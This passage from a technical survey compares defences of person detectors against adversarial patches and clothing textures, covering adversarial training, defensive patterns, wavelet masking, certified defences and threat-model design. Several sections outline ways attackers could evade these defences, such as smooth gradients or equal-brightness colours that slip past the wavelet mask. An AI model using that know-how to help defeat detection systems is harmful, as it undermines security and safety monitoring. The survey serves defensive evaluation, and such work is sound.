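Adversarial training takes even more computation when it has to cover patches, because attackers usually want one universal patch that works on many images, and the best universal patch depends on the detector's weights, which keep changing during training. In *Meta Adversarial Training Against Universal Patches*, Metzen, Finnie and Hutmacher (2021) reduced this computation by keeping a large set of patches and continually adapting it to the current model. They reported much better resistance in image classification and traffic-light detection.

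Training also requires choosing where to put each patch. Rao and colleagues' method for classifiers tries several positions and keeps the most harmful one. Li and colleagues calculated that using it on an image with n objects would take n · k · (1 + t) passes, where k is the number of attack steps and t is the number of positions tried. For an image of five people, with ten attack steps and four positions, a single training step would take 250 passes.

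A shortcut called FreeAT avoids most of this work by using a single backward pass to update both the pixels, to raise the loss, and the parameters, to lower it. It repeats this several times on the same images, starting each time from the previous pixel changes so that the attack can grow stronger.

AT can reduce clean performance by an amount that varies between detectors. In Li and colleagues' tests, a Faster R-CNN trained on faint noise scored 95.9% on clean INRIA images, compared with 96.2% for the ordinary version. But when Zhang, Chang and colleagues applied the same kind of training to YOLOv8, its clean AP was only 66.25%. They had already replaced YOLOv8's backbone, the part of the network that extracts features, because the original gave a severe trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness. Li and colleagues say that AT for detectors needs a backbone already trained with AT on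 a large image collection. They did not train any YOLO models because no such backbones were available for YOLO.

### PBCAT: small patches combined with faint noise

PBCAT (Patch-Based Composite Adversarial Training), presented at the ICCV conference in 2025, is meant to protect against adversarial textures as well as patches. The obvious way to prepare a detector for textures is to train it on larger patches, but this worked badly. When Li and colleagues doubled the side of the training patch, AP against AdvTexture fell from 50.8% to 24.6%. They suspect that a large, strong patch destroys too much of the object for the detector to learn from. PBCAT therefore combines strong changes in a small area with faint noise over the whole image:

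1. It gives each object a 50% chance of receiving a square patch. The square's centre is a random point near the middle of the object's box. With a fixed position, the detector might learn to use the patch as a clue to where the box is.
2. It makes the side of the square about 0.28 times the diagonal of the box and divides the square into an 8 by 8 grid of sub-patches.
3. It computes the gradient of the loss for each sub-patch, which shows how strongly small pixel changes there affect the loss. It keeps the 32 sub-patches with the largest gradients.
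4. It changes the pixels in those sub-patches to raise the loss, by up to 64 steps on the 0-to-255 colour scale.
5. It adds noise of up to 4 steps to every pixel in the image.
6. It trains the detector on the result, using FreeAT and repeating each batch of images eight times.

For a box of 100 by 200 pixels, the square is 63 pixels wide, and the half of the square that PBCAT keeps covers a tenth of the box. Choosing sub-patches by gradient needs no extra trials, since the backward pass already produces the gradients.

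The table shows person AP@0.5 for Faster R-CNN in Li and colleagues' tests, with each attack optimised against the defended detector. AdvPatch is the attack of Thys and colleagues. AdvTexture and AdvCaT cover the clothes of a simulated person, and AdvCaT imitates camouflage cloth.

| Defence | Clean INRIA | AdvPatch | Clean simulated | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2% | 37.3% | 86.4% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
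| APE | 96.2% | 47.9% | 81.9% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| FNC | 96.8% | 53.0% | 81.9% | 6.0% | 5.8% |
| AT on faint noise | 95.9% | 56.1% | 92.5% | 30.5% | 39.6% |
| PBCAT | 95.4% | 77.6% | 92.5% | 60.2% | 56.4% |

PBCAT's training included no clothing textures, so its last two scores are evidence that it generalises to a different kind of attack. More surprisingly, training on faint noise alone did better on both textures than all ten defences that don't use adversarial training, even though several of those were designed for patches.

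Li and colleagues also trained detectors with parts of PBCAT left out. Training on square patches alone gave 35.4% against AdvPatch, slightly worse than no defence, and less than 2% against either texture. Adding noise raised the score to 72.8% against AdvPatch but only to 24.9% against AdvTexture. Most of the gain on textures came from choosing sub-patches by gradient. Random selection gave 14.2% against AdvTexture, while selection by gradient gave 63.3% in this comparison and 60.2% in the main results. Li and colleagues do not explain the difference between the last two figures.

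PBCAT is sensitive to its settings. Keeping 70% of the sub-patches instead of 50% lowered AP against AdvTexture to 19.0%. Li and colleagues compared settings on the same three attacks they used for their main results, so PBCAT might do less well against a new attack.

The results also vary between detectors, so an operator cannot assume that the Faster R-CNN figures apply to another model. With FCOS, a one-stage detector, AP under AdvPatch was 53.9% without a defence and 58.0% with PBCAT, while noise training alone reduced it to 29.9%. With DN-DETR, a transformer-based detector, AP with PBCAT was 56.8% under AdvCaT but only 16.8% under AdvTexture.

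Training Faster R-CNN with PBCAT took 44 hours on eight NVIDIA 3090 GPUs, compared with 34 hours for noise training. For DN-DETR, the times were 48 and 32 hours. Li and colleagues say the difference comes mainly from selecting patch locations on the CPU, and they expect a better implementation to make this step faster.

### Repeated rounds of attack and retraining

Attackers can optimise new patches against a detector that resists existing ones. In *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026) ran several rounds of attack and defence on YOLOv10. They optimised first-order patches against the ordinary detector and retrained the detector on them. They then optimised second-order patches against the retrained detector, and so on, up to fifth-order detectors and sixth-order patches.

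They ran the contest in four settings, making either one or three new patches per round and retraining either on the latest patches only or on all patches so far. During retraining, each person in the COCO images had a 25% chance of carrying a patch. For testing, they optimised four more patches in each round against the same detectors and kept them out of training.

Bayer and colleagues measured person AP with COCO's stricter main score. The original detector scored 0.59 on clean images and 0.52 when plain grey squares covered part of some people as a control for obstruction. In the simplest setting, with one new patch per round and no older ones, adversarial patches lowered AP by a further 0.10 on average and by up to 0.16.

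With three new patches per round, the detectors became better at resisting later patches but worse at resisting those from the previous round. Keeping all earlier patches in the training set solved this. Clean AP stayed at about 0.58. However, the hardened detectors recovered only part of the lost performance against the next round of patches, and Bayer and colleagues conclude that adversarial training alone is not enough.

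That conclusion applies most directly to training on a small set of fixed patches. In the largest setting, the fifth-order detector trained on just 15 patches. The min-max formula requires a new worst case at every step, and PBCAT comes closer to this by updating its patches throughout training, although it limits how strong they can be. Bayer and colleagues also caution that they optimised the patches on INRIA but trained and tested the detectors on COCO, and used different patch sizes at different stages. Each patch took about 3.5 hours to optimise, which made more rounds of attack and defence impractical.

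Bayer and colleagues also tested the patches from later rounds on 21 ordinary detectors from YOLO versions 9 to 12. In the settings that used only the latest patches, second-order patches did considerably more damage than first-order ones. Attackers could therefore use a published hardened detector to make patches that work better against other detectors.

### Adding a defensive pattern to the image

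If an optimised pattern can lower a detector's scores, another might raise them again. In *Defending Person Detection Against Adversarial Patch Attack by using Universal Defensive Frame*, Yu, Lee and colleagues (2022) put the same patterned border, a universal defensive frame (UDF), around every image. They optimised the frame in competition with a patch. One stage changed the patch to lower the scores for people inside the frame. The other changed the frame to bring the detector's output on the attacked image closer to its output on the clean one. They did not change the detector's parameters.

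With YOLOv2 on INRIA, the frame raised AP under AdvPatch from 18.80% to 51.96%, while clean AP fell only from 89.63% to 88.92%. When Yu, Lee and colleagues optimised the patch with the frame in place, AP was 44.49%. Faster R-CNN did better, with a clean AP of 89.00% and an AP of 59.41% against a patch optimised the same way.

UDF performed much worse in later tests by Li and colleagues. It cut Faster R-CNN's clean AP from 96.2% to 69.1%, and under AdvPatch the defended detector scored 19.3%, worse than the undefended one. Differences in implementation may explain part of the gap from the original results, but a buyer should repeat the test before relying on the original figures.

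The frame never changes, so an attacker who obtains it can include it in every training image. *Fight Fire with Fire* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses small defensive patches, whose content and position can vary at random, to detect an attack.

Their method relies on traces that a hiding attack leaves in the detector's output. YOLOv8 normally reports boxes that score at least 0.25, but a hidden person may still have a box scoring 0.10. The defence collects unreported "person" boxes that score above 0.05 and places one of two kinds of defensive patch on or beside them:

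- A canary is a picture of an object such as a zebra, altered so that the detector recognises it in an ordinary scene but misses it near an adversarial patch. The system raises an alarm if the canary goes undetected.
- A woodpecker is a pattern optimised to restore the scores of hidden objects. The system raises an alarm if a new person appears in the output after it adds the woodpecker.

Feng and colleagues made these defensive patches using samples from a single attack method for each detector, then tested them on other methods. They measured how well each defence identified attacked images with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. On unfamiliar attacks, canaries and woodpeckers together scored 0.947, while the trained locator SAC scored 0.037. This supports the idea that patches that look different can still disturb a detector in similar ways.

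Used together, they also raised false alarms on 5.5% of clean images. The system processes about ten frames a second, so at the same rate on video, it would raise a false alarm roughly every two seconds. An alarm does not fully restore correct detection, though a woodpecker can reveal the hidden person.

Feng and colleagues tested whether randomness helps by optimising patches against the defence for 488 images. The patches got past a fixed canary in 338 images, a fixed woodpecker in 228 and UDF in 357. No patch succeeded when the system placed the canary or woodpecker at random in one of two positions and also chose the canary at random from three animals.

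Zero successes against so few options is striking, but Feng and colleagues describe the attacker's aim as a complete bypass, which means defeating every option. A patch that defeated one of two positions would still escape the alarm about half the time in a single image, and the published counts do not show how often this happened. Video would favour the defender, because the system makes a new random choice for each frame.

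An attacker could also try to push the hidden person's score below 0.05, which would leave the system with nowhere to place a defensive patch. In 40 images, this required patches averaging 1.05 times the area of the person, compared with 0.22 times for ordinary hiding. Feng and colleagues consider patches this large impractical, which is reasonable for cardboard but less so for adversarial clothes, which already cover much of the body.

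### Masking strong patterns and training against weak ones

Adversarial Spectrum Defense (ASD), from Zhang, Chang and colleagues, also uses masking, but it passes the masked image to a detector that has undergone adversarial training (AT) on faint noise. The combination is called ASD+AT. Like Local Gradients Smoothing, ASD looks for strong local contrast, but it does so at several scales to catch both broad blotches and fine speckle.

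ASD first converts the image to greyscale, with black as 0 and white as 1. It then applies the Haar wavelet transform, which divides the image into blocks of 2 by 2 pixels. If the top row of a block is a, b and the bottom row is c, d, the transform computes four coefficients:

- horizontal detail = (b + d − a − c) / 2
- vertical detail = (c + d − a − b) / 2
- diagonal detail = (a + d − b − c) / 2
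- approximation = (a + b + c + d) / 2

In one block of a black-and-white checkerboard, a = d = 1 and b = c = 0. The horizontal and vertical details are both (0 + 1 − 1 − 0) / 2 = 0. The diagonal detail is (1 + 1 − 0 − 0) / 2 = 1, and the approximation is (1 + 0 + 0 + 1) / 2 = 1. ASD combines the three details into one strength, √(0² + 0² + 1²) = 1, which is far above the level 1 threshold of 0.17, so it flags a region filled with such blocks. A faint checkerboard with values of 0.55 and 0.45 has a strength of only 0.1, so ASD does not flag it.

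The transform then repeats on the approximations, which form a grid half as wide and half as tall. For a fine checkerboard, every approximation is 1, so there is no detail at level 2. If the squares are instead two pixels wide and line up with the blocks, each block is a single colour, so there is no detail at level 1. The approximations are 2 for white blocks and 0 for black ones, so the diagonal detail at level 2 is (2 + 2 − 0 − 0) / 2 = 2. This is twice the coefficient that the same contrast gives at level 1, because each level doubles the scale of the approximations. The threshold therefore doubles too, from 0.17 at level 1 to 0.34 at level 2 and 0.68 at level 3.

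At each level, ASD averages the strengths over 3 by 3 neighbourhoods and flags those whose average is above the threshold. It then combines the flags from all levels into one mask and blurs the masked areas. This often blurs patterned shirts, but Zhang, Chang and colleagues argue that a detector doesn't usually need the pattern to recognise the wearer.

Small, distant people are more of a problem, because the coarser levels may flag their outlines and blur them away. ASD therefore runs the detector on four copies of the image, one unmasked and three with masks built from one, two and three levels. It pools the boxes and removes duplicates with non-maximum suppression. This raises the processing time on an NVIDIA RTX 3080 from 22.5 to 56.8 milliseconds per image, too slow for 25 frames a second unless the copies run in parallel.

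Pooling detections from all four copies of the image suits attacks that hide people, because the detector needs to find the person in only one copy. It should work poorly against attacks that make false objects appear, because a false object detected in the unmasked copy stays in the pooled results even if masking removes it from the other three. The published tests on detectors covered only attacks that hide people.

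Zhang, Chang and colleagues combine masking with adversarial training (AT) because an attacker can avoid the mask by lowering the patch's contrast, and training on noise is meant to help the detector resist faint patterns. The training may also make masking easier. Patches optimised against the noise-trained detector had larger wavelet coefficients than ordinary image samples at all six levels measured, while those optimised against an ordinary detector did so at only five. Under the most damaging attack tailored to each version, AP was 58.78% with masking alone and 88.00% with masking and AT. Accuracy on clean images fell slightly on INRIA and more clearly on COCO, where the stricter AP score dropped from 0.374 to 0.349.

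To support the pairing, Zhang, Chang and colleagues prove that if no pixel changes by more than ε, the strength of the change at level i is at most 2ⁱ · ε. Small pixel changes therefore produce small coefficients. The researchers also conclude the converse, that an attacker who keeps the coefficients small can make only small pixel changes, but their proof does not establish this.

A large change in pixel values does not always produce large detail coefficients. If an attacker replaces a plain black shirt with a plain white one, every pixel on the shirt changes by the maximum amount, but all the detail coefficients inside it remain zero. The change appears only in the approximations, which ASD does not compare with a threshold.

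A less trivial example is a smooth ramp from black to white over 25 pixels, rising by 0.04 per pixel. Its strengths at the three levels are 0.04, 0.16 and 0.64, all below the thresholds. A pattern of red and green of equal brightness also evades the mask, because both colours become the same grey and leave no detail. Such patterns can pass through the mask while changing pixels far more than the noise used in training.

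Only experiments can show whether patterns like these could hide a person. One of the tailored attacks penalised large wavelet coefficients but left the patch's colours otherwise free, so the optimiser could in principle have found smooth gradients or equally bright colours. ASD+AT largely withstood this attack, which supports the pairing better than the bound does. But Zhang, Chang and colleagues report only one weight for the penalty, and a different weight might give a stronger attack. An evaluator should vary the weight and also try patches made only of smooth gradients or equally bright colours.

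## Defences that come with a proof

The defences described so far are empirical. Only tests against particular attacks support them, so somebody may later find an attack that defeats them. A certified defence comes with a proof that covers every attack within stated limits, even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works.

### What a certificate covers

A patch certificate is a proof, for one object in one image, that no patch up to a given size, at any permitted position, can cause a stated failure. Most certificates allow for only one patch. The attacker can set the pixels inside the patch to any values but cannot change those outside it.

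The stated failure also needs a definition. The two main certified defences for detectors, DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker, deal with hiding attacks, and in their standard form they count an object as detected if a reported box covers any part of it. Coverage is measured by intersection over area (IoA), the overlap between the reported box and the true box divided by the area of the true box. Unlike IoU, IoA does not penalise a box for being too large, so a box around the whole image has an IoA of 1 with every object in it.

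Certified recall is the share of all true objects in a test set for which the proof succeeds. It depends on the detector's confidence threshold, so researchers choose a threshold that gives a fixed recall on clean images. If a test set has 100 objects, the detector finds 80 of them in clean images, and the proof succeeds for 18, certified recall is 18% at a clean recall of 80%. The other 82 objects may also be safe, but the proof does not show it.

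### DetectorGuard: an alarm for unexplained objects

Xiang and Mittal (2021), in *DetectorGuard*, added a second network that looks for signs of objects and compares its findings with the boxes from an ordinary detector. The defence works as follows:

1. A network called BagNet converts the image into a grid of features, each of which depends on a square of only 33 by 33 pixels.
2. A classifier slides a window over this grid and adds up the evidence for objects at each position. The result is a map of where objects seem to be, without their classes.
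3. The software erases the parts of the map that lie inside the ordinary detector's boxes.
4. If a large cluster of evidence remains, the system raises an alarm and reports no boxes. Otherwise it reports the detector's boxes unchanged.

If the second network misses an object that the detector finds, the system keeps the detection. Performance on clean images therefore stays high even though the second network is much less accurate than the detector.

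The proof depends on the small squares, because they limit how many features a patch can affect. An image of 416 by 416 pixels gives a grid of 48 by 48 features, spaced 8 pixels apart. A patch 32 pixels wide can affect at most (32 + 33 − 1) / 8 = 8 features in each direction, or 64 out of 2,304. The software also replaces negative evidence with zero, so a hiding patch can at most reduce the evidence from those 64 features to zero. The evaluator makes this worst-case change for each permitted patch position and checks whether a cluster remains inside the object's true box. If one always does, then wherever the attacker places a permitted patch, either the detector reports a box on part of the object or the system raises an alarm.

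Xiang and Mittal tested a patch covering 0.6% of the image. With YOLOv4 on the Pascal VOC dataset, at a clean recall of 80%, certified recall was 24.6% for patches far from the object, 18.6% for patches close to it and 7.5% for patches on it. Clean AP fell only from 92.9% to 92.4%, but the system raised false alarms on 4.0% of clean images. Replacing YOLOv4 with a hypothetical detector that makes no errors on clean images raised the three certified recalls only to 28.6%, 20.7% and 8.3%, so the second network is the main limit on certified recall.

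The guarantee does not cover the object's class. It could still hold for the patch by Thys and colleagues that made a person resemble a teddy bear, because a "teddy bear" box on the person would account for the evidence and prevent an alarm. The proof also does not limit false alarms under attack. The software limits how far a patch can lower the evidence but not how far it can raise it, so an attacker might be able to trigger alarms at will.

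### ObjectSeeker: detection on half-hidden images

*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) removed the need for a second network. It draws evenly spaced vertical and horizontal lines across the image. For each line, it blacks out one side and runs an ordinary detector on the other, then swaps the sides. It also runs the detector on the original image and merges the boxes from all the runs.

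In this example, an image of 400 by 400 pixels has three vertical lines, at 100, 200 and 300 pixels from the left, and three horizontal lines at the same distances from the top. A person fills the area from 130 to 270 pixels across and from 20 to 380 pixels down. They hold a patch of 40 by 40 pixels (1% of the image) between 150 and 190 pixels across and between 110 and 150 pixels down.

Blacking out everything above the middle horizontal line removes the whole patch and leaves the lower half of the person. The result is identical to a clean photograph with the same mask, so the detector's output is the same whatever pattern is on the patch. If the detector can recognise the person from the lower half of the body in the clean photograph, it will also do so under attack, and an evaluator can check this without making a patch.

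The resulting box must also survive the merging step. To avoid reporting the same person many times, ObjectSeeker drops a box from a masked image if a box of the same class from the original image covers more than 60% of it. The attacker can influence the detector's output on the original image, so they might try to create a box there that makes ObjectSeeker drop the good one. But that box would have to cover more than 60% of the lower half of the person, which is more than 30% of the whole person, so a "person" box on part of them would still remain. ObjectSeeker then replaces each group of overlapping remaining boxes with one box that encloses them all, which cannot reduce the IoA.

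In general, the final IoA is greater than

(0.6 · m − o) / g

where m is the area of the box found in the masked image, o is the area of that box outside the true box, and g is the area of the true box. In the example, m = 140 × 180 = 25,200, o = 0 and g = 140 × 360 = 50,400, so the bound is 0.30. If the detector drew the box 20 pixels too wide, m would be 28,800, o would be 3,600 and the bound would fall to 0.27. The object passes if the bound is above the required IoA, which is 0 in the standard test.

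A certificate requires this to work for every permitted position. Suppose the patch moves to the centre of the image, where it crosses both middle lines. The masks that remove it now leave only the top 80 pixels of the person, the bottom 80 pixels, or nothing. With seven lines in each direction, 50 pixels apart, the best masks leave 130 of the person's 360 pixels of height. More lines therefore make a certificate more likely, but they take more computation. With k lines in each direction, the detector runs on 4k masked images and the original, which means 13 runs for three lines, 29 for seven and 121 for the default of 30. Xiang and colleagues found little gain beyond 30.

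The table gives the certified recall of ObjectSeeker and DetectorGuard on Pascal VOC, using the YOLOR detector, one square patch covering 1% of the image and a clean recall of 80%.

| Patch position | DetectorGuard | ObjectSeeker, any class | ObjectSeeker, correct class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far from the object | 32.7% | 61.9% | 58.9% |
| Close to the object | 25.1% | 49.8% | 46.7% |
| On the object | 12.0% | 21.5% | 18.0% |

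In this test, "far" means more than a tenth of the image's width and height away, and "on" means that the patch overlaps the object's box. The last row applies to a person carrying a patch, so the most relevant figure for person detection is 18.0%, not 58.9%. The 18.0% figure also applies to an attacker who can choose any position in the image. Part of the difficulty is unavoidable, because 9.7% of the objects in VOC and 47.2% of those in COCO are smaller than the patch, which could cover them completely.

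ObjectSeeker's clean AP was 92.9%, compared with 94.3% for YOLOR alone. Its main practical drawback is speed. With ten lines in each direction and 1,280-pixel images, it took 770.6 milliseconds per image on one graphics processor and 117.4 on eight. Shrinking the images to 640 pixels reduced the time on eight processors to 39.6 milliseconds, just fast enough for 25 frames a second, and lowered certified recall only from 58.8% to 58.4%. DetectorGuard takes about twice as long as an ordinary detector on one processor, and it has better certified recall than ObjectSeeker when computation is limited to less than about 20 times the detector's normal amount.

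### Certified and empirical defences under the same attack

Zheng and colleagues tested both kinds of defence against one, two or three patches from an attack called T-SEA, but published no three-patch scores for the certified defences. The table gives person AP@0.5 for some of the defences.

| Defence | 1 patch, YOLOv3 | 1 patch, Faster R-CNN | 2 patches, YOLOv3 | 2 patches, Faster R-CNN | 3 patches, YOLOv3 | 3 patches, Faster R-CNN |
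|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.20% | 43.67% | 29.83% | 41.04% | 27.14% | 36.52% |
| SAC | 61.92% | 67.35% | 58.51% | 65.62% | 57.33% | 61.39% |
| PAD | 86.57% | 84.74% | 80.24% | 81.31% | 81.31% | 80.94% |
| NutNet | 87.42% | 86.12% | 84.04% | 83.57% | 82.09% | 81.42% |
| DetectorGuard | 68.50% | 70.63% | 68.32% | 70.04% | – | – |
| ObjectSeeker | 69.16% | 71.45% | 68.91% | 71.03% | – | – |

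The masking defences NutNet and PAD scored far higher than ObjectSeeker, although ObjectSeeker lost less when a second patch appeared. However, these AP scores don't guarantee performance under other attacks. NutNet scored 87.42% against T-SEA patches, but another patch of the same size might lower that score, so its AP against the worst such patch is at most 87.42% and may be much lower. Certified recall is a lower bound on recall under any permitted patch. Actual recall may be higher because the detector may still find some objects that have no certificate.

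ObjectSeeker's 69.16% is also a test score under one attack, so the table does not show which defence would do better against the worst patch. Comparing 87.42% with the certified recall of 18.0% does not show this either, because 87.42% is AP for people with a required IoU of 0.5, while 18.0% is recall for 20 kinds of object with any overlap accepted.

AP@0.5 may also understate what the certified defences achieve. In the worked example, a box around the lower half of the person has an IoU of exactly 0.5 with the true box. If the box were slightly smaller, AP@0.5 would count it as a false detection and the person as missed, although the certificate would still hold. AP also has no obvious way to credit DetectorGuard's alarms. When DetectorGuard raised a false alarm on a clean image, Xiang and Mittal counted every object in that image as missed.

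On these results, NutNet is the better choice for an operator who expects ordinary published patches. The case for ObjectSeeker is stronger where an attacker can put up a small poster but cannot touch the objects, since it certifies more than half of the VOC objects against distant patches. Against a patch that a person carries, a certified recall of 18.0% is too low to rely on.

### What a certificate leaves out

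A certificate applies to patches up to a given share of the image, not a given size in centimetres. On a person who measures 100 by 200 pixels in a 416-pixel image, the baseline patch of Zhang, Hu and colleagues covers about 1.2% of the image, more than the 1% used in the ObjectSeeker tests. If the person walks closer and appears twice as tall, the same patch covers 4.6%. ObjectSeeker's masks do not depend on the patch's size, so an evaluator can compute certificates for larger patches without changing the defence. However, certified recall for patches on the object falls as the patches grow. An adversarial texture is even harder to defend against, because any mask that removes it also removes most of the person.

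Two people who each carry a patch in the same picture break the one-patch assumption, so the defence needs a different set of masks. Xiang and colleagues extended ObjectSeeker to two patches by combining its masks in pairs. With 40 masks, this produces up to 820 different masked images, compared with 40 for one patch. In use, the amount of computation depends on the number of masks, which rises steeply with the number of patches. Zheng and colleagues attribute the computation to enumerating possible patch locations, but ObjectSeeker does that only when an evaluator computes certificates.

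Certified recall for patches on the object was 18.0% with a single patch covering 1% of the image, but 5.1% with two patches each covering 0.5%. The two-patch figure comes from only 200 images. It may also be too high, because the test covered only one in 2,500 of the possible pairs of positions, and an untested pair could defeat the defence. DetectorGuard showed a similar fall in a test on 50 images, from 8.7% with one patch 32 pixels wide to 3.1% with two patches 24 pixels wide, which have only slightly more area in total.

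The weak definition of "detected" also raises the figures. On KITTI, a dataset of street scenes, ObjectSeeker's certified recall for distant patches (82.3%) was higher than its clean recall (80%), because clean recall required an IoU above 0.5 while the certificate required only some overlap. Any overlap may be enough for counting people, but steering a robot around an obstacle requires the obstacle's extent. When Xiang and colleagues averaged certified recall over all required IoA values, the VOC result for patches on the object fell from 18.0% to 4.35%. They also built a version that guarantees an IoU above 0.5, but only against distant patches. Its certified recall with YOLOR was 48.3% on VOC and 37.8% on COCO.

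Neither proof covers appearing attacks. DetectorGuard passes along false boxes from the ordinary detector, and ObjectSeeker can pick up false boxes from any of its detector runs. Both papers suggest checking each reported box with a separate classifier, but neither proves that this works.

The certificates hold for any pixel values inside the patch, including ones that no printer could produce or that would not survive a change of lighting, so in this respect they are stricter than necessary. But a real patch may also cast a shadow or crease the coat it hangs on, and the proof doesn't cover these changes to pixels outside the patch.

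### Certifying an image that may already contain a patch

An evaluator needs a clean image and the object's true box to compute an ObjectSeeker certificate. A camera in use doesn't provide the true box, and its images may already contain a patch. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for image classifiers, not detectors.

Earlier masking defences for classifiers certify an image if its label stays the same under every pair of masks. Suppose a patch changes the label of a photograph from "dog" to "toaster". At least one mask covers the patch and changes the label back to "dog". Because the labels now differ, the defence cannot certify the image, even if it recovers the right label. Zhou and colleagues prove that this happens whenever a patch changes the label of an image that was certified when clean.

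Their solution uses the fact that a second patch can undo the first. The clean photograph differs from the patched one only inside the patch, so an attacker could recreate it by placing a new patch on the patched photograph. If the defence would return "dog" for every image an attacker could make this way, it must also return "dog" for the clean one. A certificate for the patched photograph therefore shows that the patch has not affected the final label, but the label may still be incorrect because the classifier may also be wrong about the clean photograph.

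MRCert handles clean and patched images differently:

1. It checks whether the original label stays the same under every pair of masks. If so, it returns that label, and it issues a certificate if the label also stays the same under every set of three masks.
2. If the labels disagree, it looks for a single mask whose label stays the same when any two further masks are added. In the example, the mask over the patch gives "dog" and should keep doing so. MRCert returns that label and issues a certificate if it also survives any three further masks.
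3. If no single mask passes, it looks for a suitable pair of masks and issues no certificate.

These checks can require many runs of the classifier. Nine masks, for example, give 255 combinations of one to four masks. On ImageNet images with patches 16 pixels wide, MRCert achieved a certified accuracy of 35.1%, whereas the earlier defence PatchCURE failed completely. The proof assumes that each image is either clean or contains one square patch within the size limit.

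Most other recent work on patch certificates also concerns classifiers. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) replaces two rounds of masking with one, so the number of classifier runs grows in proportion to the number of masks instead of its square. It assumes one rectangular patch of known size. In *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025) certify that a system will warn about a harmful patch, without requiring it to recover the right label.

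MRCert's approach would be harder to apply to detectors than to classifiers. The defence can easily check whether a classifier's labels agree across masked images, because each image gets only one label. With a detector, it would have to match lists of boxes across the masked images, and some masks would hide an object completely even when there was no attack.

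## Setting the threat model and choosing the measurements

A certificate specifies exactly which patches it covers, and an empirical defence needs a similar statement before anyone can test it. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, call this statement a threat model and divide it into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. They argue that without one, a claim about a defence is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. For example, "this detector resists adversarial patches" is untestable if nobody says how large a patch may be, and plainly false if a patch may cover the whole person.

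The table lists the choices an evaluator must make for patches, with a common setting for each and the advantage that setting gives the defence.

| Choice | Common setting | What it concedes |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Hiding people | False detections go untested |
| Knowledge | Attacker knows the detector only | The patch makes no attempt to evade the defence |
| Reuse | One patch for every image | The attacker cannot tailor the patch to a scene |
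| Size | One fixed proportion of the box | The attacker never brings a larger patch |
| Number | One per person | The defence can stop after finding one |
| Shape | Square | Locators that output squares or rectangles fit well |
| Position | Centre of the body | The attacker never looks for a better place |
| Appearance | No constraint | The patch may look unlike anything else in the scene |

A test that makes some of these concessions can still be useful if the claim about the defence has the same limits. Carlini and colleagues add that an attack outside the stated threat model doesn't refute the claim, although it may show that the defence has little practical value. For example, adversarial clothes don't disprove a claim about patches that cover a tenth of the body, but they give an operator a reason to ask for a broader claim.

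### The attacker's goal and knowledge

Each goal needs its own measurement, because a single accuracy score would mix different kinds of error. *Defending Object Detectors against Patch Attacks with Out-of-Distribution Smoothing* (2022) reports the share of true objects that have no confident box, the share of confident boxes that lie on no object, and the share of confident boxes that lie on an object but have the wrong class.

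The attack must also work on the undefended detector before a test can show that a defence stops it. Zheng and colleagues tested defences against one appearing patch, made to attack YOLOv2. Without a defence, the AP of the false "person" boxes was 35.43% on YOLOv2 but only 1.78% on Mask R-CNN, a two-stage detector. PAD and NutNet reduced it to zero on both detectors, but the patch had barely worked on Mask R-CNN to begin with.

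Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works. The defender may keep a secret only if it is easy to replace and an attacker cannot work it out by querying the system. Randomly placing canaries and woodpeckers meets this standard because the system chooses new positions for each image, whereas a universal defensive frame fails it because replacing a leaked frame means optimising a new one.

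It is easy to overlook whether an attacker reuses one patch on many objects. *REAP* (Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark of patches on traffic signs, mostly used one patch for each type of sign. Against a Faster R-CNN with adversarial training, a patch 10 inches square had an ASR of 5.1%. Optimising a separate patch for each individual sign raised the ASR to 16.0%. The lower figure suits a threat model in which the attacker prints one sticker for many streets, and the higher figure suits one in which the attacker targets a particular junction.

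### Patch size

Researchers set patch size by different rules, and how much the resulting sizes differ depends on the shape of the person's box. In the baseline setting of Zhang, Hu and colleagues, the side of the patch is 0.2 times the box's diagonal. If a standing person's box is 100 by 240 pixels, its diagonal is √(100² + 240²) = 260 pixels, so the patch is 52 pixels wide and covers 11% of the box. Bayer and colleagues make the side half of the box's shorter side, which gives 50 pixels and 10%. But if the person crouches and the box becomes 200 by 200 pixels, the patch covers 8% of the box under the first rule and 25% under the second.

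Zhang, Hu and colleagues also tested the effect of patch size. They chose Feature Norm Clipping (FNC) because it makes no explicit assumption about patch size. Using Faster R-CNN and photographs from INRIA, they increased the patch's side length in steps from 1 to 1.5 times the baseline. They kept the pattern at 300 by 300 pixels before scaling, so the optimiser had no extra pixels to work with when the patch was larger.

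At the baseline size, the undefended detector had an AP of 37.30%. With FNC, the detector scored at least about 53% against every patch tested, including patches optimised against FNC itself, a gain of about 16 points even in the worst case. As the patches grew, AP under these adaptive patches dropped quickly. At 1.5 times the baseline size, the defended detector did no better against them than the undefended detector did against ordinary patches. The defended detector's AP under non-adaptive patches, however, stayed above 60% at every size. An evaluator who only enlarged the patch, or only adapted it, would therefore have overestimated FNC's robustness.

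For the standing person, the larger patch is 78 pixels wide and covers 25% of the box. If the person is 170 cm tall and fills the height of the box, the two patches are about 37 cm and 55 cm wide. Thys and colleagues printed a patch of about 40 cm, so FNC lost its benefit at a size that somebody could still carry. The experiment covers only one defence and one detector, and other defences may fail at other sizes.

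Converting patch sizes to real lengths makes a threat model easier to judge. Hingun and colleagues specify theirs in inches, using the standard dimensions of each type of sign.

Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting attack success against the attacker's budget and extending the plot until the attack always succeeds. For a patch, the budget is its size. The plot should also include a plain grey patch as a control for obstruction.

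*Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues, 2026) reports attack success at different patch sizes for undefended detectors. The attack needs only the detector's boxes and scores. It chooses the patch's position and pattern, and enlarges the patch when progress stalls. With patches up to 80 pixels wide, it succeeded on roughly 45% to 50% of images with YOLOv5 and over 70% with Faster R-CNN. At 160 pixels, or 14.8% of the image, the figures were 65% to 70% and about 86%. A test that allowed only the smaller patches would have missed many successful attacks on YOLOv5 but fewer on Faster R-CNN.

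### Number, position and appearance

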